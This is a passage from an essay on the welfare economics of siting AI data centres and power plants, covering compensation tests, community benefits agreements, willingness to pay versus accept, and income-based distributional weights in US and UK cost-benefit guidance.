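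When the dam switches from A to B, the company loses a unit of electricity, but the town could give the company its extra unit of water. The town would then be as well off as before, and the company would have one unit of each, which it prefers, so the switch passes. When the dam switches back, the town loses a unit of water, but the company could give the town its extra unit of electricity. The town would then have one unit of each, so that switch passes too. If neither side actually compensates the other, the dam's managers could alternate between the plans forever, and every switch would count as an improvement.

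Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that when there are more than two options, even this stricter rule can approve a series of changes that ends where it began. Scitovsky's and Gorman's results have little practical importance for a single power plant, because a change and its reversal can both pass only when the change redistributes goods enough to alter the trades people want to make.

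### Richer but worse off

A more practical problem is that a change can pass the test and still lower total well-being. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 1% raise does as much good for a cleaner as for a surgeon. Suppose a plant does $1,000 of harm to a resident who lives on $20,000 a year, and brings a gain of $2,000 to a user who lives on $200,000. It passes the test, because the user could pay the resident $1,000 and still be $1,000 ahead. But if the user doesn't pay, the changes in well-being are:

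resident: ln(19,000) − ln(20,000) = −0.051

user: ln(202,000) − ln(200,000) = +0.010

Total well-being falls by 0.041. The user would have to gain more than $10,500 to make up for the resident's loss of $1,000. If the user does pay, the resident loses nothing and the user still gains 0.005, so the total rises. A utilitarian should therefore support this plant if someone compensates the resident and oppose it otherwise. Utilitarians can't separate the economic question from the political one, as Kaldor does, because whether the change is an improvement depends on who ends up with the money.

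The best-known example of where the unpaid test can lead is a World Bank memo from December 1991. Lawrence Summers, then the Bank's chief economist, signed it, though his colleague Lant Pritchett later said he had drafted it. The memo suggested that the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries, for three reasons. Illness and early death cost less in lost earnings where wages are low. Adding pollution to a clean place probably does less damage than adding it to a dirty one. And people care more about a clean environment as they get richer, since where many children die before the age of five, a slightly higher risk of prostate cancer is a less urgent concern. The memo called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". After it leaked, Summers said the passage was ironic. José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, wrote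 to him that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane".

A version of the proposal with real payments is at least arguable. If the people of a poor country understood the risks and freely agreed to take the waste for a good price, both sides might gain. But the Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require anyone to pay them or get their consent. An analyst looks for the place where the losses are smallest in money, and poor people's losses are often small by that measure because they have little money.

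The same thing can happen within one country. American agencies avoid it for deaths by putting the same value on every statistical life, but analysts often value noise by its effect on house prices. Suppose the hum of a data centre takes 10% off the price of nearby homes. A thousand homes worth $600,000 each would lose $60 million, and a thousand worth $150,000 each would lose $15 million. By this measure, the company does $45 million less harm by building beside the cheaper homes, even though the people in them sleep just as badly.

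### Does it even out?

Defenders of the test reply that judging it by one project is unfair. Someone who loses from a new road may gain from a new hospital, and if the government approves every project that passes, most people should come out ahead. Hicks himself made this argument in 1941, writing that almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time.

The argument works if the losses fall on different districts over time. Suppose each project gives nine districts out of ten $30 per resident and costs the tenth $100 per resident. If officials choose the tenth district by lot every time, then after 50 projects the average district has gained $850 per resident, and the chance that a particular district has a net loss is about 1 in 300. But a district that loses on one project in four ends up with a net loss, and one that loses on half of them ends up $1,750 per resident behind.

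Companies look for sites with gas pipelines, high-voltage lines, industrial zoning and cheap land, so a place that suits one plant usually suits the next. Each new polluter can also make the area less attractive for housing, which keeps the land cheap. In Southaven, for instance, permanent turbines will follow the temporary ones. Residents might eventually gain from projects elsewhere, but nobody is tracking whether they do, and anyone who dies because of an early plant won't benefit from later ones.

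Still, a place that companies choose repeatedly isn't necessarily worse off, since that depends partly on what the community gets in return. Loudoun County, for example, collects a great deal of tax from its data centres.

### What communities have received

Tax revenue is usually the largest benefit, and Quincy, a farming town in Washington State, is one of the best examples. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the county's annual property tax revenue rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades, while the company built more than twenty data centres in the area. Third Way, a think tank, credits tax revenue from data centres with helping to lower residents' property taxes, replace the hospital, upgrade the high school and build a public market. People in Quincy have already received these benefits. Microsoft also claims credit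 for a fall in the town's poverty rate from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. This claim is less convincing because poverty fell across the United States in those years and Microsoft doesn't compare Quincy with a similar town without data centres.

Many other places have given up much of the tax. Tech Policy Press reports that ten states each lose more than $100 million a year by exempting data centres from sales and use taxes.

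Some local governments negotiate a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises money, jobs or limits on how it will operate. These contracts are hard to find, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten of them, most of which the federation obtained through public records requests. Their terms differ enormously:

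| Place | What the developer pays | What the developer gets | Limits on noise and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million into two local funds | No tax breaks from the city | Noise no louder than existing levels; 20,000 gallons of water a day per campus |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million for schools, parks and other projects | A freeze on zoning rules during construction | 55 decibels at the boundary; 300,000 gallons of drinking water a day once a recycled supply is ready |
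| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station | 75–100% off taxes on equipment for 25 years | 60 decibels at the edge of residential property |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million, mostly over 15 years | 75% off most taxes on equipment for 15 to 20 years | None listed |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the life of the project | A 70% property tax rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million | None listed |

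Cedar Rapids is rebating about $29 in tax for every dollar the developer puts into its community fund. That is a bad deal for the city if the company would have built there anyway. But the city expects the site to generate up to $1 billion in property tax before the rebate, so if the rebate brought the company to Iowa, the city still comes out several hundred million dollars ahead. Officials often can't tell whether a company would have built without the rebate, and the company has an incentive not to tell them.

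The agreements deal much more with money than with the environment. Nine of the ten mention taxes, six mention water and five mention noise, often vaguely. The federation has no heading for air pollution, though a few agreements require cleaner backup generators. The federation concludes that none of the agreements has binding terms on jobs, but by its own account, a developer in El Paso or Warrenton that creates too few jobs loses some of its tax break or has to pay more.

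Lancaster's agreement has unusually strong enforcement. According to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, the city can ask a court to stop the data centres from operating if the owners break their promises, and can collect missed payments from a letter of credit (a bank's guarantee). But the owners owed only $250,000 when the city approved the agreement, and most of the money falls due in instalments as they finance and open the buildings. Promises about what happens when a data centre closes are even harder to assess, because several of the people the federation interviewed had never heard of one closing.

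Microsoft's own promises date from January 2026. Under its "Community-First AI Infrastructure" plan, the company says it will:

- pay enough for electricity that its data centres don't raise other customers' prices
- replenish more water than it uses
- train local people for jobs
- pay its full property taxes without asking for local reductions
- fund AI training and local charities

When Microsoft announced the plan, it said that asking the public to help pay for AI's electricity because AI will be so beneficial would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic". So one of the largest AI companies has rejected a version of the greater-good argument, at least for electricity bills. But none of the plan's five promises covers air pollution or noise, and none involves paying residents. Microsoft planned to put the promises into effect in the first half of 2026, and *Building AI infrastructure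 the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) extended them to Canada in April. The clearest example of delivery that Microsoft gave in January, a plant in Quincy that recycles cooling water, was older than the plan.

Other companies have made similar promises about bills. Under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump announced in March 2026, technology companies promised to invest in new power so that their demand wouldn't raise household rates (*How to Rebrand Data Centers*). TechSpot notes that the pledge is not legally binding. Virginia has gone further, creating a separate class of electricity rates for very large users in 2025 and a tax on data centres' electricity from July 2026 (George Mason University, 2026).

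Such protection is valuable where data centres raise bills. *Understanding How Residents Truly Feel About Data Centers and Energy Bills* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026), which used data up to 2024, concluded that they had "mostly not yet" done so in New Jersey. But keeping a household's bill the same only spares it a second loss and does not compensate it for the exhaust or the noise.

Companies also offer gifts to communities. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation centre in Saline, Michigan, about 0.02% of the $43 billion cost of the nearby data centre. Meta gave teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, $50,000 bonuses, and a developer paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Texas. The most direct offer is in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where NorthPoint Development has proposed giving every household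 $10,000 if the township lets it build a data centre for Amazon.

### Who gets the money

Nearly all of this money goes to the government that hosts the building, or to projects it chooses, but the pollution also reaches people elsewhere. Fairfax County's residents would together breathe more of the Vantage plant's pollution than Loudoun County's, though Loudoun collects the property tax. The West Virginians who live near coal plants that serve Virginia's data centres are even less likely to see any of the money.

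Even within the host town, the benefits may not go to the people who are harmed. A swimming pool is of little use to someone with asthma who lives beside the generators and doesn't swim. The buyout scheme in Festus comes closer to matching payments with losses, because owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site can choose to sell. But it pays the owner of a home, not the tenant next door who may have just as much trouble sleeping.

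Paying everyone downwind would be fairer but difficult. If the Vantage plant's estimated health damage were divided among the 2.5 million people in the wider area it affects, the average payment would be $21 to $40 a year, and administering it might cost a good part of that. Hicks's advice to count the cost of paying applies here. When harm is spread so thinly, it usually makes more sense to spend the money on cleaner equipment, which helps people even in the next state without anyone having to locate them.

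Individual payments make more sense for the few hundred or few thousand people who live closest. Their losses are large enough to be worth compensating individually, and officials can identify them from a map.

### How much is enough

The size of a fair payment depends on how we measure the loss. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to avoid the loss, and willingness to accept is the least that person would take to put up with it. The two are often fairly close for ordinary goods but can be very far apart for clean air or quiet. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed dozens of studies in 2002 and found that willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay, and about ten times for public goods such as environmental quality.

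Part of the gap may come from how researchers run their experiments. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that it disappeared for coffee mugs when they trained the participants and kept their decisions anonymous. But some of it arises because people can't pay more than they have, while they can refuse any amount they are offered. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be very large even for perfectly rational people if nothing they could buy is a good substitute for what they lose.

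The gap matters because it can decide the outcome. The household described earlier could spare $300 a year for quiet, and the firm would pay $1,000 a year to make noise. If the firm has a right to make noise, the household can't afford to buy it off, so the noise continues. If the household has a right to quiet, the firm has to make an offer, and the household might refuse anything under $3,000, in which case the quiet continues. In this example, the Kaldor–Hicks test favours whichever side already has the legal right.

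Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would reach the same arrangement whoever held the right. That is true only if holding the right doesn't change what people would pay or accept. When it does, an analyst has to decide who is entitled to the air before adding up the costs and benefits.

Analysts usually ask about willingness to pay. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended it to the US government as the more conservative choice, because people asked what they would accept can name enormous sums they don't expect to receive. That is a real problem with surveys, but asking neighbours what they would pay for clean air treats the company as already owning it, which is in dispute in Southaven. If the NAACP wins its case, the relevant question is what the neighbours would have accepted.

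The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 American adults in June and found that 65% opposed a data centre in their area. It then asked everyone who didn't support one how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, the same as the offer in Hazle Township, although that offer is per household. But 22% would accept only payments above $1 million.

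These answers don't measure the harm a data centre does. The researchers asked about support, which people may withhold for reasons other than noise or pollution, and nobody had to turn down real money. But the answers do show how hard it would be to meet Pareto's standard with a flat payment. Paying everyone the median price would leave roughly half of these people with less than they asked for. To satisfy nearly everyone, the company would have to pay most people far more than they asked for.

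The prices also rose with income, from a median of $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. A company looking for the cheapest support would therefore go to a poor town even if it paid every resident's price in full. Actually paying residents makes the Summers memo's conclusion less cruel, but the conclusion still follows.

### Who can say no

A payment can leave both sides better off and still be a bad bargain for one of them. Suppose a project is worth $500 million to a company and does $5 million of harm to a town. If the company pays $6 million, the town gains $1 million and the company gains $494 million. Any payment between $5 million and $500 million would make the deal a Pareto improvement. The amount they agree on depends on how well each side could do without a deal.

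A town is in a strong bargaining position if it can refuse permission, particularly when the company is in a hurry, but has very little to bargain with if it can't. Southaven's residents had no approval to withhold when xAI started its temporary turbines. If a plant is going to run anyway, residents are better off taking $100 than nothing, so their accepting it wouldn't show that $100 was fair.

Towns also compete with each other, and they often know less than the company does about what its project is worth. One local official told the federation that communities should decide whether they want data centres, and on what terms, before they start negotiating. A town may also give up some of its power to regulate the project later. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances that the city passes after approving the project don't apply to the developer unless the developer agrees. In Frederick County, a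 later zoning or regulatory change that limits the development counts as a breach of the agreement. If residents later find that the harm is worse than they expected, their government may have to pay for the right to limit it.

AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that such agreements "pale in comparison to legislation" because each one covers only a single project. That is a good reason to set minimum standards in law, so that a poor town doesn't have to accept polluted air in exchange for a school roof. Agreements are still useful, since a contract can cover particular streets and homes that a general law wouldn't mention. But a council's signature may not amount to its residents' consent, because some people who live beside the site will usually have voted for somebody else.

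### When the offer backfires

All of this assumes that an offer of money makes people more willing to accept a facility. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found the opposite in 1993 in Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland that was a possible site for storing low- and medium-level radioactive waste, and published the result in 1997.

Interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the store, and 50.8% agreed. They then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would compensate everyone in the village. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, and the larger ones exceeded a typical month's income. Support fell to 24.6%. The interviewers then raised the offer for those who had refused, and only one person accepted.

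Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Many residents were prepared to take the waste for the good of the country, since it had to go somewhere. Once they were offered payment, agreeing became a sale rather than a public-spirited act, and they didn't want to make that sale. If that is right, a person who would accept a burden for nothing may refuse it for $6,500, which would make no sense if payment only added to the benefits of agreeing.

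The design leaves room for other explanations. Everyone heard the question without payment first, and no separate group heard only the offer. Some people may have taken the offer as a sign that the waste was more dangerous than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered this and argued against it, but a randomised comparison would have been more convincing. People also don't always vote as they answer surveys. In 1994 Wolfenschiessen voted to accept the store, with compensation on offer, but the wider canton blocked the plan in 1995 and again in 2002.

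Other studies suggest that the collapse in Wolfenschiessen is an extreme case of something more common. When Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling surveyed people in Nevada about a proposed nuclear waste site, tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year did little to raise support, though they didn't halve it. Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber found in 2002 that people often prefer public goods, such as parks, to cash as compensation, which is some defence of Saline's lazy river.

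Evidence about data centres is thin. The June survey can't show whether offers of money backfire, because it didn't compare people who received an offer with people who didn't. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a later randomised experiment on which kinds of local investment people would prefer. It also reports an experiment that compared data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear power plants. People judged each of the other facilities on its pros and cons, but their answers about data centres seemed to reflect their view of the AI industry as a whole.

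By contrast, a survey from Harvard's Salata Institute found in November 2025 that Americans judged data centres much as they judged other large industrial projects. Both findings could be right, since opinion has changed quickly. Some of the federation's interviewees said that in the past six to twelve months, complaints about noise or pollution had turned into general opposition to data centres. A developer's offer to pay for double glazing gives someone who objects to AI itself little reason to change their mind.

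In Hazle Township, some residents called the $10,000 a bribe. They have a point, because households get the money only if the township approves the project. The payment would look much more like compensation if the company paid for measured noise and pollution once the plant was running. It would then have to pay neighbours regardless of what they had said at the public hearing, including those who had campaigned against the plant, since the noise would disturb their sleep as much as anyone else's.

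## Weighting gains and losses by who receives them

Even if nobody compensates the neighbours, an analyst can change how much their losses count. The usual method is a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a dollar gained or lost count for more when the person is poorer. The reason is that an extra dollar adds less to people's well-being the more money they have, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of income.

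To put a number on it, suppose that each 1% rise in a person's income lowers the value of one more dollar to that person by η% (η is the Greek letter eta). The value of a dollar is then proportional to income raised to the power −η. Dividing that by the value of a dollar to someone on a reference income, usually the national median, gives the weight:

w = (income / reference income)^(−η)

If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. This is the logarithmic assumption behind the earlier example of the resident on $20,000 and the user on $200,000.

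Weights can correct the bias towards building beside cheap homes. Suppose a data centre's hum takes 10% off house prices, which would cost the owners of a thousand expensive homes $60 million and the owners of a thousand cheap homes $15 million. If the owners of the cheap homes also have a quarter of the income, setting η at 1 gives their losses four times the weight, and the weighted losses at the two sites are equal. With η at 1.4, their losses get about seven times the weight, and building beside the cheap homes becomes the worse choice.

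### One plant, two verdicts

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set η at 1.4 in its 2023 guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Suppose a plant does $40 million of harm a year to neighbours with half the reference income, through lost sleep, minor illness and property damage, but no deaths. Their weight is 0.5^(−1.4), or 2.64, so the harm counts as $106 million. If the plant brings $500 million in gains to people on the reference income, it still passes easily.

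The neighbours' weight would have to exceed 12.5 to reverse that conclusion, which means their income would have to be below about 16% of the reference. With the median US household income of roughly $84,000 as the reference, they would have to live on less than $14,000 a year. That is below the federal poverty guideline for a single person, and hardly any American neighbourhood is that poor on average.

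If the $500 million instead goes to people with four times the reference income, their weight is 4^(−1.4), or 0.14. The gains then count as only $72 million, and the plant fails the cost-benefit test even though the neighbours' incomes and the noise haven't changed. So the result depends on who gets AI's gains as much as on who is harmed.

It is hard to find out who gets the gains. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising its own proposals, lists workers, suppliers, customers, lenders, shareholders and the government (through taxes) among the groups that may benefit when a business becomes more productive. Gains to shareholders would get a low weight, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. But the plant would pass again if just 8% of its gains, about $40 million, went to people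 on the reference income and the rest to the rich. A plant that runs a chatbot with millions of free users probably meets that condition, but one that does computing for a hedge fund might not.

Counting people abroad could strengthen the case for the plant even more. Gains to someone with a tenth of the reference income have a weight of 25, so about $4 million in gains to such people would offset all the harm to the neighbours. British appraisals normally exclude people abroad because HM Treasury counts only effects on UK residents, except when the proposal is foreign aid. A utilitarian has no reason to exclude them. But the same weight would apply to climate damage, which makes up most of Muller's estimate of the harm from data centres, and much of that damage will fall on poor countries.

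A large enough benefit will outweigh the harm, however high the weight. In the version of the example where the plant fails, it would pass if the gains to the rich rose from $500 million to about $740 million. This is true even if the gains are spread thinly, because a weighted sum includes every dollar, at a higher or lower rate. Limited aggregation, by contrast, would exclude a benefit of a dollar each when someone else's life is at stake.

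### Priority for the worse off

The weight described so far is utilitarian. It converts money into well-being, and the analyst then counts everyone's well-being equally when adding it up. Prioritarians count well-being itself for more when it goes to worse-off people. Parfit stated the view in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

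In *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), the legal scholar Matthew Adler turned this idea into a method for judging policies. The analyst estimates each person's well-being, based on income, health and other factors. The analyst then applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root, to each estimate and adds up the results.

Suppose a neighbour's well-being is 10 and a user's is 40. One policy would raise the neighbour's by 1, and another would raise the user's by 1.5. A utilitarian would choose the second policy because it adds more well-being. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of well-being would choose the first, because helping the neighbour adds 0.154 to that total (√11 − √10) and helping the user adds 0.117 (√41.5 − √40).

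These are units of well-being, so the prioritarian gives the neighbour more weight for being worse off, not for getting more out of the same money. The utilitarian formula gives two people with equal incomes equal weights, even if one has severe asthma. A prioritarian would give more weight to the one with asthma, whose life is probably going worse.

An analyst can use both kinds of weight together. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), part of an independent review for HM Treasury, shows how to combine them for people living at different times. It adds two terms, one for how fast extra income loses its value to a person and one for any priority given to those with less well-being. If the first is 1.4 and the second 0.6, the exponent is 2, and a neighbour on half the reference income has a weight of 4, instead of 2.64 with the first term alone.

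Utilitarians object that prioritarians knowingly choose the smaller benefit. Prioritarians can reply that the larger benefit would do nothing for the neighbour, who already has less. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a harder objection in 2009. They imagined a person who will develop either a mild or a severe disability, with equal chances, and must choose in advance between a treatment that helps only with the mild one and another that helps only with the severe one. It seems reasonable for this person to choose the treatment with the greater expected benefit. A prioritarian would favour the treatment for the severe disability even if its expected benefit were somewhat smaller, although the choice affects nobody else.

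Prioritarians also have to decide how much priority to give the worst off. If it were absolute, no gain to better-off people could outweigh a loss to the worst off, so it would be wrong to cure a million fairly healthy people if doing so gave the worst-off person a scratch. Absolute priority also wouldn't reliably protect Southaven, because its residents are far from the worst-off people in the world.

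### What governments do

US policy officially allowed weighting for a little over a year. OMB's *Circular A-4*, published in November 2023, let agencies apply the income formula with η at 1.4 but didn't require it. An agency could use the weighted total as its main estimate if it also published the ordinary one. OMB argued that every total has weights, since adding up plain dollars gives everyone a weight of one.

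The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, welcomed the change mainly because it would account for an extra dollar being worth less to someone with a higher income. In its public comments, it called ignoring this "a clear empirical flaw" in much cost-benefit analysis. The economist Glenn Blomquist, who reviewed the draft, recommended instead in *Advice on Guidance* that agencies base their main estimates on conventional market values. Sullivan (2023) warned that weights would make policymakers' choices look more scientific than they are, because the value judgement would be "buried in the numbers".

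Sullivan's warning is fair, but it applies to unweighted totals too. Treating a dollar as equally valuable to a cleaner and a billionaire is a value judgement, and it is easier to miss because the calculation has no explicit multiplier. Publishing both totals at least shows readers how much the result depends on the weighting.

On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directing OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should describe who gains and who loses, but separately from the total. Even if weights returned, the EPA couldn't apply them to the health benefits of cleaner air, because it has stopped putting a dollar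 value on those benefits and would have no figure to multiply by 2.64.

The current Green Book, from February 2026, still includes weights, using the same formula with an exponent of 1.3 after adjusting incomes for household size and make-up. British analysts may choose to use the weights, but they must also show unweighted results. The manual covers public spending and regulation, so a private company can build a data centre in Britain without anyone doing this calculation.

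### How fast does the value of money fall?

The choice of η can decide the outcome. Britain's HM Treasury uses 1.3 in the *Green Book* to compare people alive now, but 1.0 in its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting to compare people today with richer people in the future. The discounting guidance also cites an estimate of 1.5 by Ben Groom and David Maddison. The 2026 review, which Groom led with Mark Freeman, acknowledges that the two comparisons differ in principle but recommends one value for both, for simplicity. It also reports a survey of philosophers in which the median choice for discounting was 1.25.

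Here is what each value does to the plant whose gains go to people with four times the reference income:

| η | Source of the value | Harm counts as | Gains count as | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unweighted analysis | $40m | $500m | Passes |
| 1.0 | UK discounting guidance | $80m | $125m | Passes |
| 1.25 | Median philosopher | $95m | $88m | Fails |
| 1.3 | Green Book weights | $98m | $82m | Fails |
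| 1.4 | US circular, 2023 | $106m | $72m | Fails |
| 1.5 | Groom and Maddison | $113m | $62m | Fails |

The verdict changes when η is about 1.21, between the two values in British guidance. An honest analyst would report that figure and explain that the evidence can't settle whether the true value is higher or lower. If the gains instead go to people on the reference income, the plant passes at every value of η in the table.

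Economists estimate η in several ways. One is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and measure how quickly the effect of extra income shrinks as income rises. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used this method in 2008 and got a figure of about 1.3. Another method is to assume that a country's income tax takes the same amount of well-being from everyone. Under that assumption, everyone would pay the same percentage of their income if η were 1, so if richer people pay a higher percentage, η must be above 1. But tax rates also reflect lobbying and old political bargains, so they are weak evidence about well-being.

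A third method comes from the economist Arthur Okun, who compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Researchers ask people how much leakage they would accept. If η is 1.4, taking $100 from someone with four times the median income is worthwhile as long as at least $14 reaches someone on the median income. Anyone who thinks that much leakage is too wasteful should probably use a lower η, or reject the utilitarian reasoning behind the weights.

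All these methods produce a single η for everyone. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that OMB's weights treat people as having identical utility functions, as if the same income gave everyone the same well-being. This is plainly false for individuals, since someone who needs a wheelchair and a carer gets less well-being from $50,000 than most people do. The assumption is more reasonable for the averages of large groups when nobody knows which group has greater needs.

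### When the harm is death

Weighting deaths is more complicated, because agencies already use one value of a statistical life for everybody. If an analyst multiplied a value of, say, $13 million by the income weights, preventing the death of a neighbour on half the reference income would be worth $34 million, and preventing the death of someone on four times the reference income would be worth $1.9 million. The analyst would then prefer 18 deaths in the richer group to one in the poorer group.

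Applying income weights to a uniform value of life adjusts for income twice. Suppose everyone's life has the same value in well-being. The amount a person will pay for a slightly lower risk of death is then proportional to that value divided by the value of a dollar to that person, so poorer people will pay less only because each dollar matters more to them. Multiplying each person's amount by their income weight cancels the effect of income, and everyone's risk counts equally. A uniform value of life already counts everyone's risk equally, so OMB told agencies not to apply income weights to it.

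An analyst could instead use a separate value of life for each income group and then apply the weights. The weights would exactly offset the differences between those values only if the amount people will pay for safety rose with income as fast as the value of a dollar falls. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that in the United States it rises more slowly, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 instead of the 1.4 needed for an exact offset. At 0.6, people on half the reference income would have a value of life of $8.6 million before weighting and $22.6 million after it, still well above the $13 million for someone on the reference income. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that weighting on this evidence would produce "inequities in protection".

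Giving every death the same value also departs from strict utilitarianism. If richer people tend to live longer and happier lives, they lose more well-being when they die young, so a strict utilitarian would count their deaths as worse. A prioritarian might count a poor person's death as worse, because that person has had less. Treating all deaths alike avoids both conclusions, and few people would want a regulator to do anything else.

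It also means that income weights add little to the victims' measured losses when most of the harm is death. Deaths account for nearly all the estimated health damage at the Vantage plant, so income weights would apply to only a small part of the harm there.

In the worked example, the plant failed when it did $40 million of non-fatal harm to poor neighbours. If the $40 million came from about three deaths instead, the harm would still count as $40 million, less than the $72 million of weighted gains, and the plant would pass. This odd-looking result arises because the two harms are priced differently. The price of a death is a national average, whereas lost sleep and comfort are priced at what poor people can afford to pay, so they must lose an enormous amount of both before their losses reach $40 million.

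Weights can still help people at risk of death by reducing the weighted cost of protecting them. Qiang and colleagues found that catalytic controls used for only one year would prevent harm worth about 0.18 times their cost. If people with four times the reference income paid for the controls, the weighted cost would fall enough to raise the benefit-cost ratio to about 1.25, which would justify buying them. If the company passed the cost on to customers with the reference income, the ratio would stay at 0.18. OMB acknowledged that the split of such costs between owners, workers and customers is often uncertain. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses the modelling and data problems agencies would face.

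### Leaving it to the tax system

Many economists accept that a dollar matters more to the poor but think regulators should ignore this and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). Taxing high earners discourages some work, and so would giving people less protection from pollution as their incomes rose. Someone considering a promotion would face losing some protection as well as paying more tax, which would discourage them about as much as a higher tax alone. Redistributing through regulation therefore discourages work just as a tax does, and it also leads the government to reject good projects or accept bad ones.

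In the worked example, weighting led to the rejection of a plant that would bring rich users $500 million and cost poor neighbours $40 million. Suppose the government instead approved the plant and taxed the users $80 million to compensate the neighbours, with a quarter of the money lost in the transfer. The neighbours would receive $60 million, leaving them $20 million ahead, and the users would still be $420 million ahead. Both groups would be better off than if the government had rejected the plant.

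This is a strong argument against rejecting the plant if the transfer will really happen, but it isn't a reason to abandon weights. If "build and pay" is included among the options, it has the highest weighted total, at about $113 million, compared with zero for building nothing and minus $34 million for building without paying. The weights rule out approving the plant based on a payment that nobody makes, which the Kaldor–Hicks test allows.

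Whether the payment will happen depends partly on politics. *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), by the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, argues that policies based on willingness to pay systematically favour the rich, and that taxes can't be relied on to make up the difference. *Redistribution for Realists* (2022) adds that voters tend to judge each policy area separately. People who would oppose sending cash to Southaven might still think its residents deserve clean air, so a government that ignores distribution when it issues permits may never correct the result through taxes.

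Income taxes are also badly suited to compensating for local harm. Two families on $40,000 pay the same tax even if one lives beside the turbines and the other fifty miles upwind. In *Regulation and Distribution* (2018), Richard Revesz argued that the tax system is a poor remedy for the unequal effects of environmental rules, partly because money can't easily make up for damage to health. Revesz later ran the OMB office that produced the 2023 circular.

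Kaplow and Shavell's argument is most convincing when the affected group is large and differs from everyone else mainly in income. It is much less convincing for people on a few streets near a power plant, and a state environmental regulator can't raise income tax. But the regulator can require catalysts in the permit, which protects the neighbours without giving up the plant or waiting for Congress.

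### What income leaves out

Income weighting would make the non-fatal losses of most people near the Vantage plant count for less, because median household income in the most exposed areas is about 35% above Virginia's. With the state median as the reference and η at 1.4, those losses would have a weight of about 0.66, reducing their counted value by about a third. The weight does not account for residents' ethnicity or any pollution they already breathe.

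Averages also hide poor households within richer areas. A household living on $25,000 near the plant would have a weight of about 7 if the analyst treated it separately, more than ten times the weight for the whole area. OMB warned that using a broad income group can make the effects on its poorest members look smaller than they are.

Poverty and pollution often go together. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, cites a 1992 EPA report that found higher exposure to some pollutants among low-income and minority populations. But the income formula would give two equally poor towns the same weight even if one had clean air and the other already had a refinery and a steelworks. OMB noted separately that past exposure and existing illnesses can change how much a given amount of pollution affects people. An analyst can account for some of this when estimating the harm, for example by using a higher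 baseline death rate for a neighbourhood in poor health.

The weight can also account for health. Marc Fleurbaey and other economists have proposed replacing income with "equivalent income", which is a person's income minus the amount they would give up to be in good health. Someone who earns $60,000 but would give up $20,000 a year for healthy lungs has an equivalent income of $40,000. With η at 1.4, that raises the person's weight by about 75%. The method brings back the problem of asking people what they would pay, and an analyst would have to ask about each condition that makes someone's life worse. Without such an adjustment, a neighbour whose lungs are already damaged has the same weight as a healthy person who earns the same salary.

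## Losses that money cannot measure or make good

An analyst needs a dollar figure to multiply by a distributional weight, but sometimes the people facing the loss refuse to give one. In the 1970s the US Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build Orme Dam where two rivers meet in central Arizona, to store water for a dry, fast-growing region. The dam would also have destroyed wildlife habitat, flooded archaeological sites and forced the Yavapai people of the Fort McDowell reservation off their ancestral home. The government offered to buy the land, and in 1976 the residents voted 144 to 57 against selling.

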